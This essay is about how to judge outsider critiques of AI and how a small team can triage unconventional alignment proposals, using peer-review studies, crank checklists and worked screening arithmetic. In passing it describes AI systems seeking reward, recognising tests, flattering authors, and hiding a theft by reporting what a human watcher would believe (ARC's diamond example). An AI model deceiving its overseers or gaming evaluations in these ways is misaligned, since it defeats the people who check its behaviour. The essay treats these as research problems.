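Suppose an archivist with no background in computing writes that AI agents will fail at long projects because they regularly condense their notes to save space, and each summary drops details that no later summary can restore. The archivist predicts that most of an agent's mistakes will concern facts that came up only once, early in the project, while the developers expect the mistakes to be spread evenly. The archivist also expects that letting agents search their complete notes will remove the problem, and will drop the claim if those agents make the same mistakes just as often. This critique answers all three questions, and an engineer could test it in a week. The claim that agents "lack true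 continuity of purpose" would have answered none of them.

The reader should also check the scope of the conclusion. An archivist whose argument is about condensed notes needs another argument to conclude that no computer will ever manage a long project. The reader should also check whether the author knows the current state of the field. If the leading agents already search their complete notes, the critique may be useless now even if it was right a year ago. Someone in the field can often see this at once, but the author may have no easy way to find out.

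### What a successful prediction is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much a successful prediction should change a reader's mind. What matters is how much likelier the predicted event is if the critic is right than if the critic is wrong. Suppose the reader starts by giving the archivist a 5% chance of being right. Nobody knows the true figure for critiques of AI, but it is close to the 6% of InnoCentive's entrants who won anything. Suppose also that the predicted pattern of mistakes has a probability of 0.8 if the archivist is right and 0.2 if not. If the pattern appears, the chance that the archivist is right becomes

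(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

The archivist is still probably wrong, but the claim is now worth a second look. Another success of the same kind would raise the probability that the archivist is right to 46%, and a third would raise it to 77%, as long as each tests something new. If the first prediction had failed, the probability would have dropped from 5% to about 1%.

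The result depends heavily on the 0.2. If insiders also expected the pattern and gave it a probability of 0.75, its appearance would raise the archivist's chances only from 5% to 5.3%. The reader should therefore ask insiders for their estimate before the test, because people who know a result tend to believe they had expected it.

Making a prediction doesn't by itself make a critique more credible. Before the test, the reader should expect a 23% chance that their credence in the critique will rise to 17% and a 77% chance that it will fall to about 1%, which averages out to the original 5%. A critic who answers the three questions makes the critique easier to check, but the reader still has to check it.

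### The questions tried on past cases

The table below shows how claims from earlier disputes do on the three questions, judged by what a careful reader could have known at the time. A claim passes if at least two questions get a clear yes. A hit is a claim that passed and turned out right, a false alarm passed and turned out wrong, and a miss failed but turned out right. The scope column doesn't affect whether a claim passes.

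| Claim | Refutation named? | Cause and remedy named? | Surprising to insiders? | Within its evidence? | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt's promises, 1958 | No | No | Yes | No | Came true about 50 years later | Miss |
| Dreyfus's diagnosis of rule-based programs, 1965 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely right | Hit |
| Dreyfus's limit on digital computers, 1965 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Wrong | Correct rejection |
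| The perceptron theorems, 1969 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Right | Hit |
| The "sterile" conjecture, 1969 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Wrong | Correct rejection |
| The Chinese Room, 1980 | No | No | No | Not applicable | No result could settle it | Not scored |
| The knowledge principle and the plan for Cyc, 1987 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Wrong about hand-written knowledge | False alarm |
| ARC as a test that plain LLMs would fail, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right for five years | Hit |
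| The argument that form alone is not enough, 2020 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Wrong about arithmetic | False alarm |
| Compounding errors, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Wrong about the need for a redesign | False alarm |

The three questions did poorly at distinguishing right claims from wrong ones. Three of the four claims that turned out right passed, but so did three of the five that turned out wrong. At those rates, passing would raise a claim's chance of being right from 5% to only about 6%. Armstrong and colleagues likewise concluded from their own case studies that such tools are worth using but "provide only weak evidence".

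The questions were more useful for predicting how soon a mistake would come to light. GPT-3 refuted the claim about arithmetic within months, and LLMs took about three years to get past the supposed barrier of compounding errors. The "sterile" conjecture lasted 17 years, and for half a century no one could say that Rosenblatt's promises had failed. Cyc is an exception, because the project went on for decades even though its plan included a budget and a timetable.

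Scope separated the right claims from the wrong ones much better. All three claims that stayed within their evidence were right, and five of the six that went beyond it were wrong. Contemporaries noticed some of the overreach. Papert objected in 1968 to Dreyfus's generalizing from the programs of the day to all digital computers, and Block objected in 1970 to generalizing from one layer to many. But a modest claim is more likely to be true because it says less. Luck could also explain the pattern. Three of these nine claims chosen at random would have about a 5% chance of all being right. With five signs to choose from, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is about 22%.

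The critics' standing and knowledge would have helped a reader even less. Minsky and Papert put a correct claim and a wrong one in the same book, and Dreyfus did the same in a single paper, so a reader couldn't have used facts about the critics to tell which claim was correct. Nearly all the critics also knew the current work in their field, but this knowledge didn't prevent any of the three false alarms. Ignorance of that work is still a good reason to put a critique aside.

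The table is weak evidence for any of this. It has only ten rows, and anyone who fills it in today knows how each critique turned out. Some of the marks are debatable. Dreyfus said that intelligence would require non-digital machines, and counting that as a clear answer to the second question would turn a correct rejection into a fourth false alarm. The results also depend on how a claim is worded. Chollet's narrow forecast about plain LLMs is a hit, but his broader view that LLMs had delayed AGI by years would have done worse. Splitting Dreyfus's paper into two claims is also easier now than it was in 1965, though Papert did so within three years.

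The most serious problem is that every case in the table is famous. Historians remember critics who were right too early or wrong in an interesting way, and almost nobody remembers the rest. Four of the nine scored claims turned out right, a far higher share than we should expect among unsolicited manuscripts. Many of those manuscripts would probably answer none of the three questions, so the questions might work much better on them than they do here. Testing this would require a collection of forgotten critiques and readers who could score them without knowing how the claims turned out.

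### Checklists for cranks

Well-known scientists have long received such manuscripts, and some have written checklists for them. *The Crackpot Index* (1998), by the mathematical physicist John Baez, gives a paper a starting credit of 5 points, then adds 5 penalty points for each word in capital letters, 10 for claiming to be at the cutting edge of a "paradigm shift", and 40 for comparing oneself to Galileo. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without making any concrete testable predictions.

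That item is close to the third question, and a few others penalise false, empty or inconsistent statements. Most of the list concerns the author's manner. Ten words in capital letters score as many points as a lack of testable predictions. Baez also assigns 10 points for complaining that an established theory predicts correctly but doesn't supply a "mechanism". He has in mind people who demand more from a theory that already works, so this is consistent with expecting a critic who says that something doesn't work to explain why.

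Caldwell's *The PrimePages' Crackpot index* adapts the list for claims about prime numbers, partly as a joke, and subtracts 5 points for each refereed publication in a closely related area. That deduction depends on the author's record, so it would put any newcomer at a disadvantage, including a good one. Gruenberger's *A Measure for Crackpots* came from RAND, which later published Dreyfus's report. It lists 13 attributes, some about the work, such as whether others can verify it and whether it predicts anything, and others about the person, such as humility and paranoia. One of the 13 is the "Fulton non sequitur", the argument that people laughed at Robert Fulton's steamboat, so an idea that people laugh at must be good.

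Gruenberger tried his list on recognised scientists, discredited crackpots and advocates of extrasensory perception, whom he considered an open case. He already knew what most people thought of each group, so the trial could show that the list matched common opinion, but not that it could find a good idea nobody had recognised. Baez presents no trial of his index. Both lists mainly measure how closely someone resembles the people specialists already regard as cranks. Using them may save a busy reader a lot of time, but they would have caught none of the false alarms in the table, which came from established researchers writing in the normal academic way. They might have counted against Dreyfus, because his comparison of AI to alchemy irritated the people who most needed to hear his diagnosis.

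Scott Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* focuses more on the argument. In January 2008, several people had asked him about a paper that claimed to solve the graph isomorphism problem, which means deciding quickly whether two networks have the same structure. He hadn't read it, and replied that it somehow didn't seem plausible enough to spend time on. Three commenters thought the paper looked good, but it contained an error and the author withdrew it. Aaronson then tried to explain in his list how someone could make such a decision in ten minutes from the text alone.

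Some of Aaronson's signs are superficial. The first is that the paper wasn't written in TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics. He says this catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, but gives no data. Other signs take knowledge of the subject to spot. The argument may conflict with a known impossibility result that the paper never mentions, or the techniques may seem too weak for the problem. Aaronson compares this last sign to a blindfolded passenger who is driven around for twenty minutes from Boston and then told they have arrived in Beijing. Even if the passenger sees signs in Chinese everywhere, they are more likely to be in Chinatown.

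His third sign, that the argument seems to prove something much stronger and perhaps false, works outside mathematics too. People also write one word after another and make mistakes, so if compounding errors ruined every long answer from an LLM, they would also ruin every long book by a person. Anyone could have noticed this in 2023. Papert applied the same kind of test to Dreyfus by pointing out that people can't consider every fact about a horse either. The test would not have ruled out the knowledge principle, because its claim about hand-written knowledge had no such absurd consequence.

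The comments on Aaronson's post show how much these signs depend on the reader. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists found a fast method for deciding with certainty whether a number is prime, and their famous result is correct. One commenter thought their paper failed three of the ten tests because it lacked a new idea, ignored earlier work and used weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed, because he saw in it both a big new idea and difficult earlier results from number theory. He also warned that a paper can fail some of the tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong. He has a great advantage over people who judge critiques of AI, because mathematical claims are eventually settled and he can find out whether his signs worked.

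### Research taste

Experienced researchers often rely on what they call research taste, an intuitive sense of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, has suggested exercises for developing it. In one, a young researcher writes a list of ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings. Neel Nanda, who works in the same area, likewise advises students to learn from a mentor's judgement, for example by predicting what the mentor will say before asking. He points out that taste in projects develops slowly because it may take months to learn whether a project was worth choosing, while feedback on small decisions comes quickly.

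Olah and Nanda base this advice on experience, not on a study. It is probably good advice for someone learning to work within a field, where a mentor has seen many projects succeed and fail. But the exercise measures agreement with the mentor, and an outsider critique is by definition one that people with standing in the field are inclined to reject. A student who had done Olah's exercise in 1970 with almost any leading AI researcher would have learned to give neural networks a low score. To find out whether a mentor's taste also predicts results, the mentor could write down ratings for a hundred ideas, including disliked ones, and compare them with the results five years later. Somebody would have to pursue the disliked ideas too, or the low ratings could never turn out wrong.

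## Sorting unconventional alignment proposals

Alignment researchers would find it hard to run this test on their own taste, because five years later they might still disagree about which ideas had worked. They also receive more proposals than they can read in full, so they have to triage them, or sort them by how much review each deserves.

### What people can check

Most of machine learning has measures of success that nearly everyone accepts, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, but alignment has no comparable measure. If a new training method makes a model lie less often in tests, the model may have become more honest or just better at recognising tests.

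An essay on whether AI could take over alignment research sorts the field's work by how people can evaluate it:

- Some work aims to improve a number. Example: a training method that reduces how often a model cheats on programming tasks.
- Some work resembles ordinary experimental science, in which people also have to interpret the results. Example: searching a model's internal activity for signs that it is lying.
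- Some work leaves people with nothing to do but think and argue. Example: an account of what an AI far more intelligent than people would want.

The essay calls work that people can only argue about "conceptual research". Relativity took extraordinary insight, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could check it with calculations and observations. People have a good record of judging experimental science and mathematics, but a much worse one in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, where capable people disagree for generations. One reader added that supporters of a bad philosophical idea may never find out that it is bad, and can rise far enough to hire others who share it.

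Alignment researchers also disagree about which evidence counts. A researcher who expects superintelligent AI to behave quite differently from today's models will learn little from experiments on today's models, while one who trains models for a living may trust only such experiments. Both can therefore reject an outsider's work, for opposite reasons.

Whether a claim can be tested also changes over time. When Ajeya Cotra described reward-seeking in 2022, models were too weak for a useful test. Four years later, Højmark and colleagues measured it in o3. A reviewer who rejects a proposal as untestable should therefore record the date and what would have to exist for someone to test it.

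Some verdicts are hard to check. If a reviewer describes a gap in a safety plan, other people can usually confirm that it is there, but nobody can confirm just by looking that a plan has no gaps.

A team that rejects a good proposal may lose an idea that nobody else will have in time. Accepting a bad one may waste months of the team's work or lead an AI company to rely on a safeguard that doesn't work, and some faults in safeguards become apparent only when it is too late to fix them.

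### How often reviewers get it wrong

The best evidence on how experts treat novel proposals comes from medicine. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment within a grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals to 142 researchers, about 15 to each, and hid everyone's identity. Researchers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own speciality, with a difference of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more flaws.

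Novelty lowered scores by a similar amount, but only for the most novel fifth of the proposals, and a little novelty raised them. Hiding names doesn't correct this bias, and averaging more scores doesn't either, because the evaluators mostly share it. However, Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random, and they accept that very novel proposals may actually be worse on average. All the proposals concerned the same group of diseases, so even the most novel were closer to the evaluators' own thinking than an attack on their whole field would be.

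Journals sometimes reject the best work. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) followed about a thousand manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals had rejected the 14 that later became the most cited, 12 of them without peer review. But most rejections look sensible. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts later earned only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journals that eventually published them. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes a study by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna, which found that even among papers rejected by leading economics journals, those that reviewers had rated higher later got more citations. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but reviewers can evidently judge it to some extent, though not much in exceptional cases.

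Two experiments at NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning, allow a more exact estimate. In 2021 the organisers sent 10% of the submissions to two separate committees, without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report what happened to the 882 papers still under review when the authors saw their first scores:

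| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How often did the committees disagree about acceptance? | 23% of papers |
| How often would they have disagreed if both had decided by lot? | 35% |
| How many papers accepted by one committee did the other turn down? | About half |
| How many rejected papers would a second committee accept? | 15% |
| How many papers did both committees single out for special presentation? | 3, out of 29 chosen by one and 25 by the other |

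The committees agreed least about the best papers, so a more selective conference would have been more arbitrary. The 2014 experiment gave similar figures, as did *The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates the noise in another conference's reviews from 2017 to 2025.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the 2014 papers seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but had struggled to recognize good ones. If this holds for alignment proposals, a quick reading is a reasonable way to discard the worst but a bad way to rank the rest.

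Cortes and Lawrence also warned against treating agreement as accuracy. Two committees that each accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. The warning applies to LLM reviewers too. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of LLMs agree more often than human committees do, but two runs of the same model are likely to share blind spots.

Disagreement between reviewers can even be a sign that a paper deserves a second look. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* tracked 456 papers that a journal of social simulation had rejected. Among those later published elsewhere, papers whose reviewers had disagreed more tended to get more citations. This is only a correlation in one small field, but rereading such papers takes little effort.

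### The flood of machine-assisted submissions

The reviewers in these studies had a manageable number of manuscripts. arXiv, where researchers post papers in physics, mathematics and computer science before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Its artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold over the same two years, 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

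arXiv has responded with a series of rules:

- Since 1 October 2026, nobody may submit more than two papers a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit.
- Authors who leave clear evidence that they didn't check an LLM's output, such as invented references, face a one-year ban. After that, FlowingData (2026) notes, a peer-reviewed outlet must accept their papers before arXiv will.
- First-time authors need the endorsement of an established one, according to The Next Web.
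- The computer science section has restricted review articles and position papers since late 2025, Particle News reports.

Boboris calls the monthly limit a stopgap. Total submissions still rose to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The last two rules are especially hard on outsiders, who are less likely to know an established author. Someone who thinks a whole field is mistaken will also usually write a position paper.

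Much informal work on alignment appears on two online forums, which have the same problem. One is the EA Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed*, a daily reader describes opening it to find 15 or 20 posts with long, vague titles, mostly by new users. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, but most of the posts turned out to be machine-written. The forum first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but careful authors disclosed too much, and others claimed to have edited text they had hardly touched. Since July 2026 the EA Forum (2026) has therefore labelled posts automatically, using a program that estimates how much of the text an LLM wrote.

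The other forum, LessWrong, doesn't let first-time writers use any AI-written text. Established users have to put such text in marked blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score too high on its own detector. The moderators' reason is that readers want to know what a person believes and why. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, "I didn't write that sentence" is a useless answer. Neel Nanda objected that he dictates his drafts and has an LLM tidy them, and that the rule would group his posts with careless ones. The moderators replied that light editing was fine and that the detector had not flagged his posts. But a detector of this kind can only estimate whether a person or an LLM wrote the text, which doesn't establish whether the argument is good.

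Many of the new authors sincerely believe that they have made a discovery. In September 2025 one LessWrong user published a guide for people who think they have made a scientific breakthrough with an LLM's help. It advises them to check in this order:

1. Give the work to a different LLM that has no memory of earlier conversations. Present it as someone else's, because LLMs tend to flatter, and decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it.
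2. State a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, publish the prediction, and run the experiment.
3. Only then write a short version and politely ask people in the field for comments.

The LLM check proved unreliable. One reader tried it on his own deliberately eccentric essay about ageing as a defence against cancer. He got "a masterful piece of writing" from Google's model and 2 out of 10 for novelty from Anthropic's. Both models are now out of date, but an author still can't assume that an encouraging answer means much. Other readers objected that Darwin mostly explained existing observations, so a rule requiring a new experiment would have excluded him. The guide's author agreed that the rule was too strict in some cases, but said that the typical manuscript had far more basic faults, such as adding quantities in different units.

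Another reader recognised themselves in the guide and felt "crushed and humiliated". They had used an LLM to organise a theory that combined several fields, and had written to experts but never received an answer. Posting the theory publicly seemed risky in case it was good, so they decided to submit it to a journal, because reviewers there would have to make an honest attempt to judge it. The experts probably had too many similar letters to answer, but their silence gave the reader no reason to drop the theory and left the task of judging it to other reviewers. A one-line reply naming the main fault would have been more useful to everyone.

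### Good prose and invented references

A well-organised manuscript in the right technical language used to be decent evidence that its author knew the subject. Suppose 80% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones once met this standard. Meeting it would have multiplied the odds that a proposal was good by eight. If LLMs have raised those figures to 95% and 80%, meeting the standard now multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Reviewers who still judge by the prose will pass most of the bad proposals and reject some good ones written without an LLM.

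References are harder to fake, because a program can look them up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that LLMs added at least 147,000 non-existent ones in 2025 alone. Manuscripts that arXiv rejected had 4.5 times as many invented references as those it accepted. Even so, 79% of the invented references got through, because arXiv's moderators don't systematically check references.

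An automatic check for invented references would therefore take little effort and be worthwhile, but failing it is weaker evidence against a proposal than it may seem. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were spread thinly over many papers, most of which otherwise cited real work. They were also more common among authors with few earlier publications, and outsiders to a field often have none in it. A reviewer who finds an invented reference has good reason to return the manuscript for correction, but not to conclude that its main idea is wrong.

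Work that an LLM had a large part in should probably be accepted for review if checking it takes much less time than reading it. Rejecting all such work would be simpler, but in 2026 that rule would have excluded OpenAI's October results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians could accept before reading it because a computer had checked every step. An experiment with published code can be quick enough to check, but a long conceptual argument can't, so a person should have to take responsibility for the argument.

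### Ways of working with unfinished ideas

Alignment researchers have developed several methods for making use of proposals that don't yet work. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats research as a game. One player proposes a way to align an AI, the other describes a plausible situation in which it would fail, and the first revises the proposal or gives it up.

ARC used the game in 2021 on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, an AI guards a diamond while the owners watch through a camera. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may have information that the diamond is gone while the owners see nothing wrong. The problem is how to train the AI to report the theft. An obvious proposal is to reward it for correct answers in cases that people can check. The counterexample is an AI that learns to report whatever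 a person watching the screen would believe, which gives the right answer to every training question but leaves the theft unreported.

In early 2022 ARC invited the public to play the game. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, but nobody solved the problem. The method suits triage because one counterexample can rule out dozens of similar proposals and shows each author exactly what to fix. But the imagined failure may never happen with real systems, so the game can rule out methods that would have worked.

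Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, proposed in 2021 that anyone with a plan for training a safe AI should tell a training story. They would have to explain what kind of algorithm the training should produce, why that algorithm would be safe, and why training would produce it rather than another that scores equally well. ARC's obvious proposal lacks the last explanation. The format helps find missing steps, but a complete story can still be false, and a proposal that isn't about training, such as a new way to audit AI companies, doesn't fit it.

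Adam Shimi, then at the AI company Conjecture, looked for value in proposals he expected to fail. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* he wrote that he wouldn't bet on any current approach to alignment, but that many of them had clarified part of the problem. He pointed out that Copernicus's system did not at first predict the planets better than Ptolemy's, but still led to later progress. Shimi therefore recommended asking what a weak idea might develop into, and wanted researchers with many different ideas.

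One reader replied that many bad ideas had also looked bad at first, and asked whether the ideas that looked bad but later succeeded had shared any feature people could have recognised. This is a serious objection, because anyone can imagine a great future for almost any idea. Another reader thought a few people should try to prove alignment impossible, as Gödel proved that an aim many mathematicians took for granted could not be achieved. That is good advice if the result is a real theorem with a stated scope. Like the theorems about perceptrons, it would be useful even to people who later found a way around it.

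Shimi tested his view in Refine, a three-month programme that Conjecture ran in 2022 to help newcomers develop their own approaches to alignment. It took one small group, and in November he announced that no second was planned. With only one group and no comparison, we can't tell whether such programmes find better ideas than ordinary training does, though the experience suggests that supporting unusual researchers takes more continuous effort than a company with other priorities can easily provide.

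AE Studio, a software company with about 150 staff, chose to make many cheap attempts. It argued that the popular approaches might all fall within a small part of the range of possible ones, and listed ten neglected ideas, from brain-computer interfaces to lobbying for public research money. One idea was to copy the overlap between how the brain represents oneself and others, which neuroscientists associate with empathy. In 2024 Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tried this by training LLMs to process statements about themselves and about other people in similar ways. In a test in which a burglar asks where the valuables are, the training reduced how often one small model sent him to the wrong room from 74% to 17%.

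The result is modest, because many people would consider it right to lie to a burglar, and the test provides little evidence about a capable model that deceives its developers for reasons of its own. But the experiment turned a vague-sounding idea into a measurement that others can repeat or improve, which matters more for a screening procedure than whether the idea eventually succeeds.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sought outsiders through its Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with £15 million. The project invited economists, complexity theorists, cognitive scientists and others to apply for grants to work on a published list of problems. As with InnoCentive, the sponsor chooses the problems, so an applicant who thinks they are the wrong ones has to look for support elsewhere.

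### A two-stage screen

None of these programmes shows how a small team should divide its time. In an invented example, a team receives 1,000 proposals, of which 5 are good. It spends ten minutes screening each one, and passes 80% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones. It then spends three hours reviewing each proposal that passed, and accepts 75% of the good ones and 5% of the bad.

- The screen takes 1,000 × 10 minutes, or about 167 hours. It passes 4 good proposals and about 100 bad ones.
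- The review takes 104 × 3 hours, or about 310 hours. It accepts 3 good proposals and 5 bad ones.

After about 480 hours, the team has 8 proposals, 3 of them good. Reviewing all 1,000 for three hours each would have taken 3,000 hours and yielded an average of 3.75 good proposals and about 50 bad ones. The screen loses less than one good proposal on average and saves more than 2,500 hours.

The outcome depends heavily on how many proposals were good to begin with:

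| Proposals | Good ones | Accepted in the end | Good ones among these | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 35 | 30 | 570 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 480 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 or 6 | 0.6 | 470 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 53 | 3 | 4,680 |

In the last row, machine-written text increases the number of other proposals tenfold, while the number of good ones stays at 5. The team works almost ten times as long to find the same 3 good proposals, which make up only 6% of those it accepts.

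The calculation also assumes that bad proposals that pass the screen are no more likely than other bad proposals to pass the longer review. That is optimistic, because proposals that pass the screen probably look good. If the review accepted 20% of the bad ones instead of 5%, the team would end up with 23 proposals, still only 3 of them good. Checking for different faults in the review than in the screen reduces this problem.

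A team that has only 100 hours can pick 200 of the 1,000 proposals at random and run both stages on those. It will probably miss most of the good ones, but it won't favour authors it has heard of.

### Measuring what the screen misses

Nobody knows the true pass rates for alignment proposals. To estimate them, the team can give a random sample of the rejected proposals the full review. Reviewing 50 would take 150 hours. If the screen is as good as assumed, only about one of the 900 rejects is good, and the sample will almost certainly miss it. If the screen has thrown out 45 good proposals, there is about an 85% chance of reviewers recognising at least one in the sample.

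A sample of this size can therefore show that the screen is failing badly, but it can't confirm that the screen works well. Even if none of the 50 sampled rejects is good, about 6% of all rejects could still be. If ten teams with similar screens pooled their samples and found no good proposals among 500 rejects, that figure would fall to about 0.6%.

A quicker method is to plant proposals of known value, rewritten so that the reviewers don't recognise them. If 16 of 20 good proposals pass, the true pass rate for good proposals is probably between 56% and 94%. This takes little more than three hours of screening. Its weakness is that the planted proposals come from ideas the field has already accepted, so the team should include some that the field rejected at first. Neither method can detect a good idea that the reviewers would fail to recognise even after three hours.

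### A procedure for a small team

1. Publish the rules, including how much time each proposal will get and when authors can expect an answer.
2. Remove names and affiliations, and let a program check the references. Return a manuscript with invented ones and allow a single resubmission.
3. Spend ten minutes checking whether the author names a refutation, a cause and a surprising prediction, and whether the conclusion goes further than the argument. Ignore the prose.
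4. Mark novelty separately from faults, so that an unfamiliar idea doesn't lose points merely for being unfamiliar. If time allows a second reader, pass any proposal on which the two disagree.
5. In the full review, try to write one concrete counterexample. Send it to the author and allow one reply.
6. If a small experiment could decide the matter, run it or pay someone to do so before arguing any further.
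7. Give a random sample of the rejects the full review, and publish how many good ones it contained.
8. Tell every author in one sentence why the proposal stopped where it did. If the reason is that nobody can test it yet, put it on a list to reopen when somebody can.

The team can save itself much of this work by asking authors for a single page with the following:

- the claim in one sentence, and the systems it applies to
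- the result that would make the author give it up
- the closest existing work, and what the proposal adds
- the smallest experiment, proof or worked example that bears on it, with an estimate of the cost
- for a training method, why training would produce the intended behaviour and not an imitation of it
- for a purely conceptual argument, the premise that the author considers weakest
- which parts an LLM wrote, and a statement that the author can defend all of them without its help

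An LLM can fill in such a page too, so the page doesn't prove the author is competent. It is meant to let a reviewer find and check the claims in ten minutes. The exchange over the counterexample is harder to fake, especially if it happens on a short call.

### Does such a filter favour easy problems?

The most common objection to filters of this kind is that they favour ideas people can test today, while the hardest questions in alignment may concern systems that don't exist yet. A team that selects for quick experiments could fill its programme with small improvements to current models and turn away the only person working on those harder questions.

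The objection is partly right, and a team can respond in two ways. First, it can accept tests other than experiments. Christiano's game needs no laboratory, and ARC applied it to a problem about AIs more capable than any that existed at the time. Arguments about superintelligence also often have consequences for simpler cases, which people can work through on paper. Second, the team can reserve some of its review time for conceptual proposals and compare them only with each other. A fifth of the 310 review hours in the example is enough for about 20 proposals.

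Those hours will probably produce more mistakes than the rest, because people are worse at judging such work. A team that believes the hardest problems are conceptual should accept those mistakes and reserve more than a fifth of its hours. But it still needs a way to reject proposals. An argument gives the team nothing to work on, however important its subject, if nobody can test it, it is too vague to have a counterexample, and it has no consequences for any simpler case.
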